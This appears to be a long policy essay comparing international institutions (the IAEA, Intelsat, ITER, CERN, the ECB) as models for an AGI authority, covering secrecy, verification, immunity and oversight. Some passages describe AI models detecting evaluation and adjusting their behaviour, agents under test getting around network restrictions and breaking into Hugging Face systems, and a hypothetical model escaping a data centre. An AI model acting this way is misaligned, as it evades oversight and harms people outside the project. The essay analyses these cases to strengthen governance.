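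Stricter secrecy would probably not have kept the inspectors in Iran, because the bombing damaged cooperation far more than the leaks had. But leaks are a bad way to inform the public, because whoever leaks a report chooses the moment and the journalist, and may pass on only the pages that suit one side. If the agency published a summary on the day the Board received each report, leaking the report would achieve much less.

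### Sorting what an AGI authority would know

An AGI authority would hold some information that could help people cause a catastrophe, and some that is merely embarrassing. The treaty should separate the two in advance, because officials who can classify anything will be tempted to classify their own mistakes.

| Information | Who could safely see it | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, with inspectors running tests on its premises | A digital fingerprint of the tested model |
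| Results of dangerous-capability tests | A few cleared experts, tribunal judges and members of parliament | The danger level, and what the authority did about it |
| Chip locations | Inspectors and the host country, with other members able to request checks | National totals and the share inspected |
| Incident reports | Other developers at risk, immediately | A full account once the fault is fixed, or a summary after 90 days |
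| Votes and reasons | Everyone | All of it, except details that fall under the rows above |

Model weights need the tightest protection, because a thief who copies them has the model. The authority should not keep its own copy, since that would give thieves a second target. It could instead publish a fingerprint, a short string of characters computed from the weights. Anyone who later had access to the weights could recompute the fingerprint and check whether the developer had released the model that the inspectors tested.

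Chip locations are less sensitive than they seem, because the largest data centres are visible from space and hiding their addresses from the public achieves little. Publishing details such as the layout of the power supply or the guards' routines is dangerous, since these would help a saboteur. Small clusters are a harder case, because thieves might use a published list to find them. The US–China coalition's duty to pass all its findings to both governments would help each check the other. But it would also give both a list of targets in third countries such as Brazil, which would get no such list in return.

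Companies will want to keep incident reports secret to protect their reputations, which is a poor reason when another developer may be about to make the same mistake. The 90-day limit would give a company time to fix the fault and stop the authority from waiting indefinitely for the company's consent.

Votes are the easiest information to justify making public. The ECB does not publish how each governor voted, partly to protect governors from pressure at home. That reason would not apply to the council of an AGI authority, because its members would be governments, and voters ought to be able to put pressure on their governments.

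Somebody also has to settle disputes over what is secret. Iran suggested a commission that would do this and investigate leaks, like the confidentiality commission at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. An AGI authority could use a similar body, but with the power to order disclosure as well as to punish it. If it could only punish disclosure, everyone who appeared before it would be asking for more secrecy.

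### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Dangerous findings are hardest to handle when nobody can fix the problem quickly. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about such a case. Researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact discovery dates.

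On 28 November, Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, discussed outsiders' speculation that AI companies were withholding such results, and gave a reason to doubt it. A week later, two of the companies confirmed that they had been. During that week, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer cryptography, while in a joint statement with two other agencies it denied any immediate and widespread threat. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) write in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

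Britain learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels. Its cybersecurity agency confirmed that the finding was new and valid but would not identify the algorithms, and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

Withholding the methods was clearly right, because replacing cryptography takes years. Even the two companies, which are hurrying, don't expect to finish their own switch until the first half of 2027. The order in which governments found out is harder to defend. A bank in Brazil may depend on the same algorithms as one in Boston, but two American companies and the American government decided what to tell the Brazilian bank. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American networks, and it can use a weakness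 until other countries fix it.

An international authority could do somewhat better. It could tell every member on the same day which systems to replace and by when, and have cryptographers from several countries confirm the finding. It could also set a date for publishing the methods and let the cryptographers postpone it only if they gave reasons. But some members would want to exploit the weakness themselves, and naming the algorithm would tell their experts where to look. The authority might therefore have to recommend replacing a wide range of older systems without identifying the broken one, much as the American agencies did.

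### Proving a claim without revealing the secret

Cryptographers have a tool for cases like this, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces somebody that a claim is true without revealing why. Suppose a colour-blind friend holds a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and doubts that they differ. The friend hides them, swaps them or not, and shows them again, and you say whether they changed places. If you were guessing, you would have about one chance in a million of being right twenty times in a row, so twenty right answers should convince your friend that the balls differ without revealing which one is red.

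In March 2026 Google used this method to announce that a quantum computer could break a common form of encryption with far fewer resources than experts had thought. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, by Google Research, explains that the company had consulted the US government and wanted to let others check the claim without giving them a roadmap for an attack. According to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), the researchers published a fingerprint of their secret circuit, the sequence of operations that the computer would perform. A checking program then ran the circuit on 9,000 random inputs, and the proof was meant to show that the program had run correctly and the circuit had passed. A circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would have only about one chance in 8,000 of getting them all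 right.

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how researchers at the security firm found bugs in Google's checking program, though the mathematics was sound. They used the bugs to forge a better result than Google's. One forged proof "showed" that the attack needed none of a basic type of operation, which is impossible (Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*). Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims still stand. But Bischoff says the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days. Once rivals have proof that a solution exists, they know the search is worth their time.

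Inspectors of AI would face opponents with much larger budgets than a security firm. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reviewed ways for governments to check each other's compliance while revealing as little as possible:

- **Locating chips.** A chip could answer signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This reveals its rough location only, but a government that extracted the chip's secret key could fake the reply.
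- **Ruling out large training runs.** Inspectors could limit the flow of data between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still answer users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need to see the hardware, but not the code.
- **Checking declared work.** A secure processor attached to each chip could compare what the chip was doing with what its owner had declared, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it.
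- **Testing a model.** A sealed area of a chip could run only code that both sides had approved, so the inspectors would not see the weights and the developer would not see the tests.

Most of these methods needed years of research when Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024. They thought one version of the secure processor could be ready to fit to existing chips in under two years, but doubted that the sealed areas on existing chips could withstand a determined government. The draft US–China treaty still relies mainly on human inspectors. Human inspection works today, but it requires governments to let foreigners into their data centres, which the technical methods are meant to avoid.

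From 1996 to 2002, the US, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment that would measure plutonium from a warhead and show only a green or red light, so that inspectors would learn nothing about the warhead's design. The two governments never used it. Each side had to trust that the other had not tampered with the equipment, and an AI inspector would have to trust a sealed chip in the same way.

Even with perfect equipment, an AGI authority would face a problem that nuclear inspectors do not, because recent AI models, unlike uranium, can detect when people are evaluating them and adjust their behaviour (Rost, 2026). In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost argues that disclosure works well against trade secrets, but that even full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this problem. An authority could therefore prove that it had tested the right model with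 the right questions, publish an honest result, and still mislead the public about how the model would behave in use. It should at least publish how often the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

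## International bodies that run a technology themselves

If the authority trained the model itself, as in Forethought's plan, it would be testing its own work. An operator that stops misses its own deadlines, whereas a regulator loses little by telling a company to stop. An operator's contractors may also come to understand the system better than the officials supervising them. The operator can use what it has built, and if it earns its own income, parliaments can't restrain it by withholding money.

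### The atomic authority of 1946

In early 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its State Department asked five consultants how an international body could control atomic energy. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), they proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant able to make material for bombs. Governments and companies could do safer work, such as running small research reactors, under licence.

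The consultants wanted ownership because they thought inspection alone would fail. If countries could run their own uranium mines for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to find out what each mine was for. Giving the Authority a monopoly would remove that task by making any other mine illegal, whatever its purpose. The same reasoning favours a monopoly on training AGI, since inspectors who found a huge training run outside the project would know it was illegal without reading its code. But a ban on all such runs, like the one in the US–China treaty, gives inspectors the same advantage without creating an operator.

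The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also recommended that the Authority's engineers do much of the inspecting. It argued that an agency that only policed others would struggle to attract good scientists and would fall behind the field. Engineers who built plants could also make them easy to audit, and the Authority could leave a uranium deposit in the ground if its output would be hard to track. This is a good argument for having engineers inspect other people's plants, but it leaves open who would inspect the Authority's own plants.

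*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* briefly suggested that a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, oversee the Authority much as congressional committees and the Bureau of the Budget oversaw American agencies. Congress can cut an agency's funding by majority vote, but a single veto could have blocked the Security Council from acting against the Authority.

The consultants had thought harder about seizure. UN guards could not hold a plant against the surrounding country's army, so the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries. If one government seized those on its soil, others would have similar plants on theirs. The consultants also expected that the seized plants would take a year or more to produce enough bombs to affect a war. Forethought would spread its data centres for a similar reason, but a government that seized one with a working model inside might be able to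 use the model the same day.

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the US in the UN's atomic energy talks, presented a revised version that June. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) gave the Authority the sole right to research atomic explosives, so that it would know more about them than any government. It also called for swift punishment of violators, which no country could veto. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, recount that critics such as Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind the original report, thought the veto was irrelevant because if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation would collapse and the others would respond as they saw fit, with or without a vote.

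The Soviet Union also objected to the ownership. Its delegate Andrei Vyshinsky argued that the agency could paralyse many countries' development and would be an international trust that the US dominated through its reliable majority of votes. The timing also favoured the Americans, who would keep their bombs until the controls were working, while an early survey would reveal the Soviet Union's uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan would probably have failed even with better diplomacy, because any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the US would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its existence. The UN General Assembly approved a version in 1948, according to UN debate records, but the Soviet Union never accepted it. The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects reactors but does not run any.

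### Intelsat and its largest shareholder

Governments created a shared operator for satellite communications, Intelsat. Its first rules, reproduced in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1964), let members own the satellites and vote in proportion to their share of the costs. Comsat, a private company set up under an act of Congress, was the American member and began with 61% of the votes.

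Comsat could take ordinary decisions alone. For important ones, such as the budget or the type of satellite, it needed the support of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. For certain decisions about the first satellites, 8.5% was enough if the committee of members had not agreed within sixty days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so with their help Comsat could overrule all of western Europe on those decisions. Countries that joined later could hold no more than 17% between them, so new members could never push Comsat's share below about 50.6%.

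Comsat also managed Intelsat, drafting the budgets, recommending the satellites and choosing most of the contractors. *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) notes that Comsat acted for Intelsat in the contract for the Intelsat IV satellites. The committee reviewed Comsat's accounts and had to approve contracts above $500,000, but Comsat held most of the votes. The main protection for the other members was that Comsat needed the extra 12.5% of the votes to approve large contracts and its own pay.

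The 1964 agreement called for permanent rules by the start of 1970, but they came into force three years late, in February 1973. Under the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), votes on the board still followed each member's use of the satellites, but no governor could cast more than 40%. The other governors shared any excess equally. A substantive decision needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, whatever their shares. The US therefore could not pass anything alone, and it needed three allies to be sure of blocking a proposal. Intelsat also got its own executive staff, who answered to the board and gradually took over from Comsat.

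The US gave up its majority although nothing in the agreement forced it to. The old rules stayed in force until members holding two-thirds of the shares approved new ones, so the US could have blocked any change. It probably compromised because a telephone network is worth little unless other countries connect to it, and because the Europeans could have built their own satellites. America's partners in an AGI project might have much less to offer once the model worked.

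Forethought's plan, which gives the US a majority with no cap, resembles Intelsat's 1964 rules more than its 1973 rules. A 40% cap would stop the US from making ordinary decisions alone, and America's partners should ask for one before the project starts.

In 2001 Intelsat's members transferred the satellites to a private company, under pressure from the US Congress, and kept a small intergovernmental body to check that the company still served poorer countries. Investment funds bought the company in 2005, and it filed for bankruptcy protection in 2020. Customers had other satellites and undersea cables by then, so the sale did limited harm. Selling an AGI project would give investors control of a technology that governments had pooled their money to keep out of private hands. Forethought lists transferring the project's intellectual property to a company among the decisions that need two-thirds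 of the vote. That threshold seems too low for a step that could be irreversible.

### ITER and the French nuclear regulator

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that the EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the US are building in southern France. The EU pays about 45% of the construction cost and the others about 9% each. The council of members must make its most important decisions unanimously.

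In 2006 the partners in ITER, the international fusion project, expected to spend about €5 billion and to switch the reactor on in 2016. By 2024 the cost had passed €20 billion, and that July the managers asked for €5 billion more and moved the start of research to 2034. Part of the problem is that members mostly contribute parts from their own industries instead of cash, so the director general has to fit together components from suppliers who answer to seven governments.

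The ITER treaty requires an outside review of the management every two years. The 2013 review was so critical that its summary leaked. It identified the problems and helped bring in a new director general in 2015, but it could not stop the delays.

The European Parliament has no authority over ITER, but it helps set the EU's contribution and votes each year on the accounts of the EU agency that supplies Europe's parts. The EU capped its spending on the project at about €3 billion for 2014 to 2020. These budget powers give the Parliament some influence, but not much over safety, because cutting funds for a half-built machine that has already cost billions mainly delays it and makes it more expensive.

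The French nuclear safety regulator has been the most effective check on ITER. International organisations are usually exempt from much of their host's law, but ITER's members agreed that it would follow French rules on nuclear safety. In January 2022 the regulator refused to let ITER begin welding together the reactor's main chamber, partly because some sections did not fit properly and it had doubts about the radiation shielding. ITER stopped, and later removed a section it had already installed.

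The regulator had set a hold point, a stage that ITER could not pass without permission, so the engineers had to show that the work was safe rather than the regulator having to prove that the reactor was dangerous. France badly wanted ITER to succeed, so the case suggests that a host country's regulator can be strict with a favoured project if ministers cannot give it orders.

### CERN's collider and Galileo's security board

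CERN, the particle physics laboratory on the French-Swiss border, has more freedom. Each member state has one vote on its council, although they pay according to their national income. The national audit office of one member state checks the accounts. CERN writes its own safety rules, and the French and Swiss authorities review its radiation safety under an agreement with the laboratory.

Before CERN switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared that it would create black holes able to destroy the Earth. CERN asked five physicists, four of whom worked there, to assess the risk. They concluded that there was no danger, mainly because cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions for billions of years without harm. A committee of mostly outside scientists agreed. Opponents still went to court, but an American judge ruled that he lacked jurisdiction, and in 2010 the German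 Constitutional Court declined to hear a complaint from a woman who wanted her government to intervene.

The physicists were right, and scientists anywhere could check their argument because the evidence about cosmic rays was public. Outside experts could not check an AGI project's safety case in the same way without access to the model, so a panel made up mostly of the project's own staff would deserve less trust.

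Nine days after the collider started, a faulty electrical connection released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel and damaged dozens of magnets. Nobody was hurt. CERN itself investigated the accident, published the cause and took more than a year to restart the machine. It had little reason to hide anything, since the damage was on its own property and it needed to know the cause to prevent another accident.

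The EU's satellite navigation system, Galileo, shows how to separate safety decisions from operations without a new organisation. An EU agency in Prague runs the services, and its security board must approve each satellite launch. The board is part of the agency but decides independently, and the agency's director cannot replace most of its members because they represent national governments. When Galileo's services failed for almost a week in July 2019, the European Commission also appointed an independent board of inquiry.

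| Operator | Owner | Voting | Auditor | Who checks safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 | Its members | By share of costs | The members' own committee | Nobody under the agreement |
| ITER | Seven members | Unanimity on major decisions | A board chosen by the members | The French nuclear regulator |
| CERN | Its member states | One vote each | A member's national audit office | CERN, with French and Swiss review |
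| Galileo | The EU | EU procedures | European Court of Auditors | A separate board for security |

### Why people usually cannot sue an international body

Most international organisations have immunity, so national courts cannot hear cases against them. This immunity usually comes from the founding treaty or an agreement with the host country. Intelsat, however, began without an immunity clause, as *Comsat and Intelsat Miscellaneous Materials* points out.

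The best argument for immunity is that it protects an organisation from its most powerful host. Without immunity, an American judge could freeze the chips that Forethought's project kept in the US, or order the project to hand over its records, even if every other member objected. Immunity would therefore protect other members, such as Germany and Japan, more than the project's staff.

People outside the organisation can suffer severe harm. In October 2010 sewage from a UN peacekeeping base in Haiti contaminated a river and started a cholera epidemic that killed about 10,000 people. Victims sued in New York, and in 2016 an appeals court confirmed that the UN was immune. The UN's agreement with Haiti provided for a commission to hear such claims, but nobody ever set it up. The UN apologised in December 2016 without accepting legal responsibility. Of these cases, this is the closest to an AI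 system escaping from an international project, because something dangerous left the organisation's premises and harmed people who had no say in its work.

The US Supreme Court limited this protection in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019). The corporation, part of the World Bank, had lent $450 million for a coal power plant in the Indian state of Gujarat. Local farmers and fishermen sued, saying the plant had polluted their water and ruined their catch. A 1945 American law gives international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments. That immunity was almost complete in 1945, but people can now sue foreign governments in American courts over commercial activities. The Court ruled by seven votes to one that international organisations have only the immunity that foreign governments have today.

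The villagers still lost, because lower courts found that their complaint was essentially about events in India. The ruling also doesn't apply to organisations whose treaties grant wider immunity, as the UN's does. An AGI project that sold access to its model would be clearly commercial, so its founders would have a strong reason to write complete immunity into its treaty. If they did, they would owe outsiders another way to get compensation.

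### Who could stop the project's own training run

Forethought's project would approve its members' large training runs but would not need anyone else's permission for its own. It would follow a safety policy that two-thirds of its own votes had approved. The board could stop a run, and a government could do so by cutting the power to the data centres on its territory. But the board and these governments would all be owners of the project, with money invested in its success.

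MacAskill recognises part of this problem. In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought argues that a private company is the least likely developer to end up ruling the world, because its government is far stronger, can monitor it and can take it over. No one has that power over a government's project. Other countries might still threaten war or cut off its chip supply, but a coalition that included the main chip-making countries would have much less to fear from such threats. Sharing the project among governments therefore restrains each government but weakens the outside checks on the group.

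The treaty could make up for some of this by copying ITER's hold points. The project would need written permission from a separate safety office before it started a very large run, let a model use the internet or released it. The office would need its own budget, and the project's director should have no say over who led the office. Countries outside the project could appoint some of the office's members, because they would share the danger without expecting much of the profit. The US would probably resist this, but it could accept outside members more easily if their power were limited to delaying a run until the project met published safety conditions.

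Suppose a model escaped during a test in a Dutch data centre and copied itself onto computers at a Brazilian university. If the project investigated itself, as CERN did, it would be tempted to blame a contractor's software, and the contractor would blame the project's instructions. Countries usually assign aircraft accidents to investigators who are independent of the airline and do not decide who should pay. An AGI treaty could set up a similar team and give the country that suffered the harm a place on it. The project's computers should automatically send the team copies of their records, so that neither the staff nor the model could alter them afterwards. The investigators would also need AI tools from another source to read those records, because it would be unwise to rely on models closely related to the one that escaped.

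Compensating the university would be harder, because members are not normally responsible for an international organisation's debts. The International Tin Council ran out of money in 1985 after years of propping up the price of tin. It owed hundreds of millions of pounds, and British courts held that its member governments did not have to pay.

Space law is a better model. Under a 1972 convention, a country that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite causes on the ground, even if nobody was careless. When an international organisation is responsible, the claim goes to the organisation first. If it has not paid what it owes within six months, the member states that have joined the convention must pay. An AGI treaty with the same rule would give finance ministers a direct interest in the safety office's work. However, proving which model had caused a loss would be harder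 than identifying a fallen satellite, and no government could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

### The case for public operation

The main attraction of a public project is that it could pause, because it would have no investors demanding a return and, if it were the only project, no rival to overtake it. Forethought thinks that even a few months' delay at the right moment could be hugely valuable. It also argues that company boards were never designed to control political power, so a chief executive whose company built AGI might ignore the board. Governments would probably take over such a company anyway, and might do so in a hurry.

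These are strong reasons to prefer a public project to an uncontrolled race, but a public operator also has motives to keep going. Ministers want results before they leave office, and members want contracts for their own industries. If China stayed out, the race would continue between two larger teams. MacAskill also accepts that the project's larger training runs would bring AGI sooner. He thinks the ability to stop and start is worth having less time before AGI, which is reasonable only if somebody would use that ability.

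The body that runs a technology does not also have to regulate it. The US Atomic Energy Commission made material for bombs, promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that it put promotion ahead of safety. Until after the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Both countries could make regulation separate by passing an ordinary law, but the members of an AGI authority would have to amend a treaty, so they should separate operation from regulation at the start.

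The consultants of 1946 were right that inspectors need to understand the technology as well as its builders do. A safety office could meet that need by hiring its own researchers and giving them full access to the project's models. The treaty could reserve a fixed share of the project's computing power, perhaps 5%, for their tests and bar the project from taking it back when it fell behind schedule. The project's engineers could still help inspect outside developers, but the safety office should make the final decision on those developers' training runs, because the engineers would otherwise be licensing their own competitors.

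## Where the comparison with existing bodies breaks down

The ECB and the IAEA rely on governments to carry out their decisions, outsiders can follow their work with some effort, and most of their mistakes leave time for correction. An AGI authority might lack all three restraints. But it could hold less power than the ECB if its task were narrow. Without such an authority, whoever controlled AGI might answer to even fewer people.

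### Who carries out the decisions

In 2020 the German Federal Constitutional Court could put pressure on the ECB without ordering it to do anything, because the ECB's bond purchases depended on national central banks such as the Bundesbank.

The IAEA depends on governments even more, as Iran showed by refusing to readmit inspectors to its bombed sites. Murphy reported that by November 2026 the agency had been unable to track Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. According to four Western governments, the Director General saw no technical obstacle to inspecting the sites.

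This dependence is a crude check, because it protects governments with something to hide as well as those with a fair complaint. But it makes it hard for either body to impose a decision that most of its members consider outrageous.

Highly capable AI could remove much of the check that reliance on human staff places on an authority's power. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that many breaches of the law go unpunished because officials have limited time and attention, and that AI agents could detect and penalise even the smallest ones. It warns that this would give unprecedented power to whoever controlled the agents. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a similar restraint on national governments, which rely on soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders. Automated forces would make their refusal matter less.

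Suppose an AGI authority ordered a Dutch data centre to shut down. If Dutch officials had to cut the power, they might refuse, and the Dutch parliament could question them about their decision. If the centre's chips needed a licence that the authority renewed remotely, the authority could shut the centre down without anyone in the Netherlands helping.

The US–China coalition would still depend on governments because it relies mainly on human inspectors, and IAIGO would because it relies on the UN Security Council. Forethought's project would depend on governments less once it had a model that could do much of its members' work. The founders of any authority could keep it dependent on governments by requiring host-country officials to carry out a shutdown. A host might refuse in order to protect its own company, so the treaty could make any refusal public and let the other members vote to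 have the authority carry out the shutdown itself.

### Decisions that people cannot follow

Parliaments can hire economists to work through the ECB's reasons for a rate rise and physicists to check how a laboratory measured a particle of uranium. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government take for granted that such checks are possible, because the people who govern have always thought in roughly the same way as the people they govern.

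Rost tests the assumption by imagining that an AI system far more capable than any human institution holds a limited public role, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. People can override or dissolve the system and must periodically renew its authority, and it tries to do its job. Rost asks whether this arrangement could meet six requirements, and illustrates each with an existing institution.

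| Requirement | What it asks | Existing example | The imagined AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people assess the reasons for decisions that bind them? | A Wisconsin court let judges consult a secret risk score, but with warnings | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Must the body inform, answer and face consequences? | Central banks largely pass | Depends on technical progress |
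| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators had to step down within six months | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power? | The European Commission partly passes | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | National parliaments can object to draft EU laws but not block them | Fails, but better design might help |
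| Resilience | Can others cope if it breaks down? | Financial supervision gained extra layers after 2008, but remained weak | Fails, but better design might help |

Existing bodies do better on some of these tests than on others, and Rost thinks this is partly what makes them tolerable. A central bank may explain itself badly but still have to face a competent committee, and politicians can replace its leaders. Rost also relies on legislators being able to change a central bank's mandate. The EU's legislators cannot change the ECB's, so it has fewer working checks than Rost's typical central bank.

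In a companion paper, Rost rates the IAEA's safeguards system strong on accountability and subsidiarity, adequate on legitimacy and resilience, and strained on the other two criteria. These are one person's ratings, and the accountability rating mostly reflects how well the agency holds countries to account rather than whether anyone can hold the agency itself to account.

The imagined AI fails on legitimacy because giving people access to its reasoning would not be enough for them to understand it. A patient reader can follow a judge's 200-page opinion, but if the AI is useful because it thinks in ways people cannot, limiting it to reasoning they can follow would remove that advantage. It fails on non-domination because, as the philosopher Philip Pettit argues, people are unfree if somebody has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, even if that person is kind and never uses it.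 Restructuring the institution would not remove power that comes from the AI's greater ability.

These failures would also happen together, because overseers who cannot judge the AI's work for themselves are less able to assess its reasons, hold it to account or contest its decisions.

Rost is more hopeful about the other two failures. Several AI systems with different goals could check each other, so that one breakdown would not be a catastrophe, although systems trained in similar ways might well share the same faults. Subsidiarity is harder, because the AI's role could grow in three ways, each with its own remedy:

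- **Success.** Legislatures see the AI doing well and hand it more work. A constitution that is hard to amend would slow this down.
- **Crisis.** The AI steps outside its role in an emergency, and people approve afterwards because it worked. Governments could write the emergency rules in advance.
- **Unclear boundaries.** Checking chips leads to checking energy supplies, and then to industrial policy. An independent tribunal could decide where the role ends.

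A sceptic could say that Rost built the answer into the test, since a theory that requires people to follow their governors' reasoning will rule out any governor they cannot follow. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same test. This shows that the test can distinguish between institutions, but it does not fully answer the objection. The paper's classification of the failures is more useful, because the founders of an institution can use it to see which problems a better treaty might fix.

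### How much applies to an authority run by people

None of the three main designs would put an AI in charge, so part of Rost's argument does not apply to them. Members could still dismiss a human Director-General, question the staff and cut the budget. Any domination would come from the people who controlled the AI, and elections, courts and budgets were designed to restrain people.

Concerns about legitimacy carry over much more. If an AI recommended halting a training run and the officials could not work out why, their written reasons would only summarize advice they had to take on trust. The High Authority was in this position in the Meroni case, when it adopted the Brussels bodies' figures without being able to add anything to them. The Wisconsin court allowed judges to use the risk score only as advice, which works as long as they can form their own opinion.

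This problem is less serious when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. An AI might search millions of satellite images and electricity records and conclude that a warehouse in Brazil contains an illegal data centre, which inspectors could check by visiting. But if it predicted that a model would remain safe for ten years, nobody could check the answer in time. The treaty could let officials act quite freely on AI advice that is easy to check, but require independent evidence for decisions that rest on advice they can't check in time.

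The authority should also publish how often its officials reject the AI's advice. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar measure for AI companies, which counts the decisions that changed after somebody challenged them. A rejection rate near zero could mean that the advice was excellent or that officials had stopped evaluating it, so auditors would need to examine a sample of cases.

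### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A central bank can usually correct its mistakes, at least in part. The ECB raised interest rates in April and July 2011, as the euro crisis worsened, and had reversed both increases by December. But people who lost their jobs in the meantime did not get those months back. The German judges also warned that the longer the bond purchases went on, the harder it would be for the ECB to end them without endangering the monetary union.

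A decision to release an AGI model's weights is permanent as soon as somebody copies them. Other decisions could become permanent gradually. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares dependence on AI to dependence on a power grid, which people can switch off only with immense disruption. People would also lose the skills they needed to take back the work they had handed to AI.

This weakens accountability, because accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct. A hearing after a catastrophe might do no more than assign blame correctly. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people control an irreversible decision only if they can prevent it. They propose that every AI company publish how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Comparing the two times cannot prove that a system is safe, but it would show whether checking was falling behind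 development.

The people who check AI systems can be slow to react. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider importance until an audit in July. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable agents.

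In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery, and they criticise the panel's own opacity. Their disagreement with the panel is limited, since the panel also thought the company had overlooked basic cybersecurity. By both accounts, the people responsible had two months of warning signs and did not act on them in time.

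Irreversibility is a stronger objection to some of an authority's powers than to others. A training run that the authority wrongly halts can usually resume, though patients may wait longer for a medicine the model would have helped to find. But if the authority wrongly approves a release, it may never be able to recall the model. A treaty could therefore let a few officials order a short halt but require wide agreement for a release.

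### A narrow task and better tools for overseers

A body that only counted chips and checked them against agreed limits would have far less discretion than the ECB. Rost's companion paper adds that inspectors checking physical things do not need to be as capable as what they inspect. Tests of a model's abilities lack this advantage, because they can show that an ability is present but not that it is absent.

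A chip-counting body would also depend on governments to admit its inspectors. For the same reasons, it would be a weaker guard against dangerous AI. Founders who wanted more protection than chip counts could give would have to grant the body more discretion, which would bring back the problems Rost describes.

AI might also make the authority easier to oversee, especially for small legislatures without specialist staff. An AI assistant could read every inspection report, compare this year's explanations with last year's and draft the questions an expert would ask. Rost notes that weaker supervisors can partly oversee stronger models, so overseers may not need the best system available.

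But the members who asked about Monte dei Paschi mainly lacked the files, and no assistant can analyse a document the authority withholds. The assistants would therefore be most useful to cleared legislators and auditors with full access.

### Compared with companies and single governments

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that an international AGI project should be judged against the alternatives, because someone else would otherwise build the technology. According to the paper, the only alternatives are large technology companies and national governments. The table compares both with a treaty body on the three parts of accountability.

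| | A few companies | One democratic government | A treaty body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Mostly what they choose to publish, plus what regulators demand | Much of it secret, with briefings for some legislators | Reports to members, and to the public only if the treaty requires it |
| Questioning | Regulators, courts and invited evaluators | Its own legislature, courts and press | Member governments, and parliaments only if the treaty provides for it |
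| Consequences | Fines, lawsuits and lost customers | Its own voters can remove it | Members may dismiss its head or cut its budget, but immunity usually blocks lawsuits |

Companies are poor at informing outsiders. Rost's companion paper finds that none of the three parts works under the companies' voluntary safety commitments. Outside observers thought Anthropic's May 2025 revision of its safety policy weakened it, but no outside body could demand a justification. Outside scrutiny has improved a little. California now requires reports of serious incidents, the European Commission can fine the developers of general-purpose models, and in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. Yet Rosenbacke and colleagues found no leading company that had described who outside the company could stop any of its activities.

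Companies face more consequences for their actions than their critics often acknowledge, because people can sue them and governments can shut them out of a market. An international organisation with full immunity would face neither threat. But fines and lawsuits come after the harm, so they are a poor safeguard against an irreversible mistake.

A national project would be easier to protect from theft than an international one, and the country's citizens could vote out the government in charge. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation* warns that a national project would concentrate a great deal of power and could be used to undermine democracy. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that governments have always had to worry about protests and unrest, and that one with advanced AI might predict and prevent them. Voters could then remove the government only if it were willing to accept the election result.

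Forethought thinks a project run by a coalition of democracies is less likely to lead to dictatorship, because each government fears the others and will insist on checks. MacAskill prefers such a project on balance, but worries it would concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would.

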